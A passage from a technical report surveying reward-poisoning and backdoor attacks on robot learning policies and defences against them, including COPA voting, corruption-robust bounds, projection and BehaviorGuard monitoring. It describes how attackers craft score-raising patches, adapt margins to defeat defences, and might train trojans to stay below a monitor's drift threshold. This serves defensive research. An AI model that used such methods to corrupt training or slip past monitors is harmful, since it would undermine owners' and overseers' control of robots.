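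Nobody has tested any of this on a robot that learns from its own physical attempts while someone rearranges the scene. Luo and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and used the physical arm only for the final trials. When Robometer scored videos of those trials, it gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all the policy's attempts. The scoring error therefore also occurs with real images, and their test predicts that training on such images would make wrong-drawer failures more common. The fleets described earlier provide no direct evidence, because none is known to take its labels from a visual reward model.

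Nobody appears to have published a direct attack on a robot's visual reward model as of early December 2026, although a recent one could have been missed. Published attacks that place a printed patch in the robot's view target the policy that controls its movements. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the patch is meant to make a vision-language-action model carry out an action the attacker chooses whenever the patch is visible. Wang, Han and colleagues designed a patch after observing only the start of the robot's task in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), and it lowered success rates in simulation and on real robots. These are evasion attacks because they don't change the policy.

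Similar methods might work on reward models, which are also large networks that combine images and text. But a patch that raised every score equally would not steer the robot toward any particular action. To teach a specific mistake, the patch would have to raise the score only when the robot makes that mistake, for example by coming into view when the wrong drawer opens.

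## Training methods that tolerate corrupted rewards

If a robot's owner can't keep false rewards out, they can still change how the robot learns from them. These defences all assume a limit on the attacker, because if all the rewards could be arbitrarily false, they would contain no information about the task.

### Working backwards from the poisoned rewards

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead by a margin ε, as in the minimum-change attacks by Rakhsha and colleagues. They measure the change by the square root of the summed squares of the changes to individual rewards. The defender receives only the poisoned rewards. It works out which true rewards such an attacker could have started from, then chooses the policy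 with the best worst-case performance across them.

Their example has one state and seven actions. The attack changes only three of the rewards, so the other four actions can be left out. The margin is 1.

| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward | Probability under the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 1/3 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 1/3 |
| C (target) | 3 | 8 | 1/3 |

An undefended learner picks C and earns 3. The defender reasons that an economical attacker lowers a rival only as far as necessary, so only actions exactly 1 behind C can have been lowered. If the attacker took x from A and y from B, the cheapest attack also added x + y to C. The true rewards are then 7 + x, 7 + y and 8 − x − y, where x and y are unknown but not negative. A learner that picks the actions with probabilities a, b and c earns on average

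7a + 7b + 8c + x(a − c) + y(b − c)

If c were larger than a or b, a large enough x or y could make the average true reward arbitrarily low. C has the highest poisoned reward, so the defender makes c as large as possible without exceeding a or b. Each action then gets a probability of one third, and the average true reward is 22/3, or about 7.3, whatever x and y are. The loss compared with the best action falls from 7 to 2.7.

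Alternating between A and B would earn 9.5 here, but the defence still uses C because x and y might both be zero, which would make C the best action.

For tasks with several states, the same reasoning leads to a linear program, which standard software can solve. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In a chain of four states, it scored 0.03 on the true rewards, compared with −0.42 for the target policy and 0.34 for the best policy. A chain of 100 states took less than two seconds to solve. The method needs a table of states and accurate transition probabilities, which a robot working from camera images doesn't have.

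The defender must also assume an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the true margin is larger, the defence returns the attacker's target policy and gives no protection. In the three-action example, an attacker could defeat a limit of 2 by using a margin of 2.5, which increases the size of the change to the rewards only from 6.2 to 7.4. But a high limit can reduce reward when nobody has attacked. If the honest rewards of the two best actions are 10 and 9, the defence alternates between them and loses 0.5 on average.

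An attacker that changes the rewards more than necessary can also break the guarantee. Suppose it lowers B to 6.9 instead of 7. Only A is now exactly 1 behind C, so the defence alternates between A and C. It earns 6.5, which is below the guaranteed minimum of 7.5 calculated from the poisoned rewards. Random noise can hide ties in the same way. A looser test for ties helped in noisy simulations but can lower the score when there is no noise. Exact ties would be rare if a robot estimated its rewards from a limited number of success labels.

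The guarantee also depends on how the attacker measures the size of its changes to the rewards. If it minimises only the largest single change, some tasks allow no guarantee. In an earlier version of the paper, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) add that when actions strongly affect which states the learner visits, the defence can lose more reward than the target policy would, even against an attacker that changes the rewards no more than it needs to.

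### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats the choice of margin as a repeated game. In each of T rounds, the attacker chooses a margin and the defender simultaneously guesses it. The attacker then learns the defender's guess and how the defender makes its guesses. The defender learns only how well its policy scored on the true rewards.

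The defender uses Exp3, an algorithm that chooses at random but increasingly favours options that have scored well. With D possible guesses, its total score falls behind that of the best fixed guess by at most the order of

√(T · D · ln D)

With 20 guesses and 10,000 rounds, this gap is about 0.08 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constants. If the environment chooses the true rewards adversarially, no defender can make the gap grow more slowly with the number of rounds, T. If the true rewards instead come from a fixed distribution, a second algorithm reduces the growth to log T against a fixed attack and to between T^(1/4) and T^(1/3) against adaptive ones. This algorithm requires the defender to see the full true rewards and the attacker's strategy after each round.

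Even the first algorithm needs a trustworthy score for every policy it tries. There are usually too many policies for an owner to ignore the poisoned rewards and test each policy with that score. In a simulated navigation task with nine states and 512 policies, a learner that tested policies directly began to improve only very late in 10,000 rounds. Exp3, which compared only 20 guesses, improved much sooner. A defender that always used the same guess kept falling further behind.

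The defender must also know how the attacker calculates the false rewards. Nika and colleagues prove that if the attacker can switch between two methods, a defender that doesn't know which one the attacker is using can fall behind by an amount proportional to T.

### A limit on total corruption

Researchers in corruption-robust learning assume a limit, C, on the total change to the rewards and study how a learner's regret grows with C. They assume nothing about the attacker's goal.

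A learner that treats all records equally is vulnerable wherever it has little data, as the earlier example of the rarely tried grip showed. Uncertainty weighting gives less weight to records from unfamiliar situations. For a learner with linear rewards, let u be the uncertainty about an action, which is roughly 1/√n after n trials. A false reward of size c, in a record with weight w and uncertainty u₁, shifts the estimate for an action with uncertainty u₂ by at most

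w · c · u₁ · u₂

If the learner sets w to α/u₁, or to 1 if that is smaller, the shift is at most α · c · u₂. All the false rewards then shift the estimate by at most α · C · u₂, wherever the attacker puts them. With α = 0.1, a first trial gets a weight of 0.1, and a record gets full weight after about 100 trials. Genuine records of rare successes also lose weight, so the learner is slower to discover good but unusual actions. For a neural network, the uncertainty has no exact formula and must be estimated.

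*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) applies this idea beyond linear tasks. Leaving out factors that describe the task, the regret over T episodes is at most of order

√T + C̄

where C̄ is the amount of corruption the learner is set up to tolerate. This holds only if the actual total C is no larger than C̄. Above that, the paper falls back on the trivial bound T. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves a bound of the same form for learners that build a model of the task.

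The earlier attacks show why the bound includes C̄ even if nobody attacks. An attacker who alters rewards only when the learner departs from the target policy must change them by a total proportional to R, the learner's regret on clean tasks. A learner that withstands more corruption than this must therefore have higher regret on some clean tasks.

*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a regret bound with a milder dependence on C. Apart from constants and one further term that doesn't depend on C, it is

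U + √(U · C), where U = H² · S² · A · log²(T)/Δ_min

H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and Δ_min the smallest reward gap, so large gaps help here as they did for Q-learning. This version assumes that the learner sees the losses for all actions after each episode, including those it didn't take. The adversary also sets those losses before the learner acts, so C includes changes to the losses for actions the learner never tried. Someone who labels a robot's attempt has already seen it, and only the labels they falsify count as corruption. The bound therefore doesn't contradict the argument about R.

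It is also too loose for a small task. With H = 10, S = 20, A = 4 and Δ_min = 0.1, U is about 300 million after a million episodes, while the total reward that could be lost is at most 10 million.

Corrupted transitions are harder to tolerate than corrupted rewards. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reports that if an adversary controls all the transitions, the lowest achievable regret against policies that may use the whole history grows as √((S · A)^H · K) over K episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. With 10 states, two actions and 10 steps, (S · A)^H is about 10¹³. Learners can do much better if the total change to the transitions is small.

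### False rewards in a share of the records

A limit on total corruption is poorly suited to modeling an attacker who can write any number into a record, because one huge reward uses it up. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, instead assume that the attacker can change each reward by any amount with probability ε. For each state and action, their learner stores all the rewards it has received and averages them after excluding extreme values. It also rejects an average that falls outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate.

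After long training, the largest error in the Q-table is at most of order

σ · √ε ÷ (λ_min · (1 − γ))

where λ_min is the share of steps spent on the rarest state-action pair and σ bounds the size and spread of the rewards. They also prove a lower bound. For any learner, some task and attack produce, with probability at least 1/4, an error of at least

c · σ · √ε ÷ (1 − γ)

where c is a fixed constant and σ bounds only the spread.

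A task with one state and one action shows where √ε comes from. Suppose ε = 1%. In one version of the task, the true reward is 10 in 1% of steps and 0 otherwise, and the attacker changes nothing. In the other, the true reward is always 0, and the attacker changes it to 10 in 1% of steps. The learner receives the same data in both versions, but the true average rewards are 0.1 and 0. With γ = 0.9, the Q-values are 1 and 0, and no method can determine from the data which is right.

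The two bounds depend on ε and γ in the same way, but on λ_min differently. If 100 state-action pairs are equally common, the upper bound is 100 times the lower bound. In that case, with σ = 1, ε = 1% and γ = 0.9, the upper bound is about 100, although no Q-value can exceed 10.

If the true rewards have no randomness, the learner can recover the reward for each state and action exactly by taking the median, as long as fewer than half of the rewards recorded for that pair are false. This doesn't work for success labels, because outcomes vary between trials. A grip that succeeds in 60% of trials and one that succeeds in 90% both have a median label of 1. Discarding extreme values doesn't help much either, since false labels have the same values as true ones, 0 or 1. If successes are rare, discarding extremes may remove all of them.

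Maity and Mitra assume that the attacker can alter only randomly selected rewards. A human attacker would concentrate on a few situations, and theorems about learning from stored data allow for this. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), for example, the attacker reads the whole dataset and then changes any share ε of it, up to half.

An offline learner needs good data coverage, meaning enough records of the situations that a good policy would encounter. Suppose the best policy spends half its time at a station that makes up only 0.5% of the dataset. An attacker who can alter 0.5% of the records can falsify every record of that station. The offline learner can't collect more data there, as an online learner could.

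Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, measure coverage with a number κ, which is larger the less the dataset covers what the best policy does. At the station, κ would be about 100. With enough data, their learner's policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

H³ · √(s · κ · ε)

where ε is the share of altered attempts and s the number of features that matter. Earlier bounds had the total number of features, d, in place of s. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, the new bound is about 32 times smaller. However, a necessary step in the calculation is impractical for large problems. A faster version replaces √ε with ε^(1/4), which raises the bound about threefold when ε is 1%, and even this version has a step for which no fast algorithm is known.

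With H = 10, s = 10 and κ = 2, and ignoring constants, the bound is below the maximum total reward of 10 only if ε is under five in a million. The bound shows how the loss grows with corruption and poor coverage, but a robot's owner can't use it to estimate the harm.

### Votes among separately trained policies

COPA (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) lets an owner calculate a guarantee for a particular dataset. It divides the recorded attempts into separate parts, trains one policy on each and has the policies vote on every action. If an attacker adds or removes one attempt, only one part changes, so at most one policy's votes can change.

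Suppose 50 policies control the arm that holds a tray, and 34 vote to hold on while 16 vote to let go. Each changed vote takes one from the first group and gives it to the second, so the lead of 18 shrinks by 2. Eight poisoned attempts leave a majority of 26 to 24. Nine produce a tie, and a fixed rule decides the outcome. In general, an action is safe against K poisoned attempts if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2K

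If an attempt's contents determine which part it belongs to, an attacker's change to them can count as one removal and one addition. Assigning attempts to parts by serial number avoids this.

The certificate shows that the vote would be the same without the poisoned attempts, but not that the action is good. Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger K, but each policy then learns from less data. Two other versions of COPA combine votes over successive steps.

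A guarantee for the total reward is harder, because one changed action can lead to states that the original run never reached. COPA searches every sequence of actions that K poisoned attempts could cause and reports the lowest total reward. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million sequences. The search also requires a task without randomness, which rules out most physical work. Wu and colleagues tested COPA on two Atari games and a simulated driving task.

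*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* removes some of these limits, with guarantees that cover continuous actions and tasks with random outcomes. It uses differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can have much influence. In simulations, the method certified at least half of normal performance with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The noise can reduce performance on clean data.

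Both methods assume the attacker acts before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Park, Fazel and Dvijotham) studies certificates against attackers who watch a learner and adapt during training, but not specifically for reinforcement learning.

### Disarming a trojaned policy

An owner who receives a finished policy can't repair its training, but can change the observations the policy receives or the actions the robot carries out. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues change the observations in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They collect observations from a setting without triggers and find the directions in which these vary most, which form the "safe subspace". They then project every new observation onto this subspace before the policy receives it.

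Suppose an observation consists of three numbers and only the first two vary in normal use. A trigger that changes the third number disappears in the projection. A trigger made of ordinary variation, such as a familiar object in an unusual place, remains. The guarantee therefore assumes that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. Under this assumption, the cleaned policy comes within ε of the best return after a number of clean observations of order

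D/((1 − γ)⁴ · ε²)

where D is the number of values in an observation. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this number by 10,000.

Bharti and colleagues reported good results on two Atari games, but a later comparison was less favourable. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, tested the projection against their own defence, which monitors the policy's actions while it runs. At each step, BehaviorGuard calculates a drift score:

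½ · Σ ((p_k − μ_k)/σ_k)²

where p_k is the probability the policy gives to action k, and μ_k and σ_k are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. If the score is unusually high for five steps in a row, the software starts to replace the policy's action with a reference action half of the time. The reference is the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

The table gives average scores under the TrojDRL attack. The differences between BehaviorGuard and normal play are small compared with the variation between games.

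| Game | No defence, no trigger | No defence, trigger | BehaviorGuard, trigger | Projection, no trigger | Projection, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 | 212 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 | 282 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 | 902 | 825 |

The projection weakened the trigger but also roughly halved normal performance, probably because it removed details that the policy needed. BehaviorGuard left normal performance almost unchanged. SHINE, a method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, scored higher in Breakout and Space Invaders but took almost seven hours, while BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes. Against an attack that keeps false rewards within the normal range, BehaviorGuard restored full performance, while SHINE recovered 72% of the performance lost to the attack.

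These results might not carry over to a robot. A trojaned arm could drop its tray during the five steps before the defence reacts. After that, half of the harmful commands would still get through, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of the next five would. The reference action depends only on the time, not on what the camera shows, so a robot might reach for a cup in the wrong place.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the clean baseline may need updating when the policy changes, which would be every 50 training steps in Learning While Deploying. They also haven't tested against attackers who train a trojan to keep its drift score low, and they leave extending the correction step to continuous actions for future work.

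### What a robot fleet would need

These defences were tested on small tabular problems, video games and other simulations. None appears to have been tested on a vision-language-action model or on a physical robot learning from its own attempts.

COPA's idea could be adapted to a fleet, but the data would be better divided by robot than by attempt. If the attempts were divided into 50 parts, even a unanimous vote would be guaranteed to withstand only 24 poisoned attempts, and the average robot in the 96-robot run made 102. If the robots were instead divided into 12 groups of eight, false labels from one robot would affect only one policy, and a vote of nine to three would withstand two compromised groups. A person who labelled for robots in several groups could still change several votes.

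The policies would also need a way to vote on continuous movements, since two networks rarely command exactly the same one. Averaging their commands is risky because if half the networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average goes straight into it. If every group started from the same pretrained network, poisoned data used to train that network could affect all the votes. The owner would also have to train and run 12 large networks, each learning from only a twelfth of the fleet's attempts.
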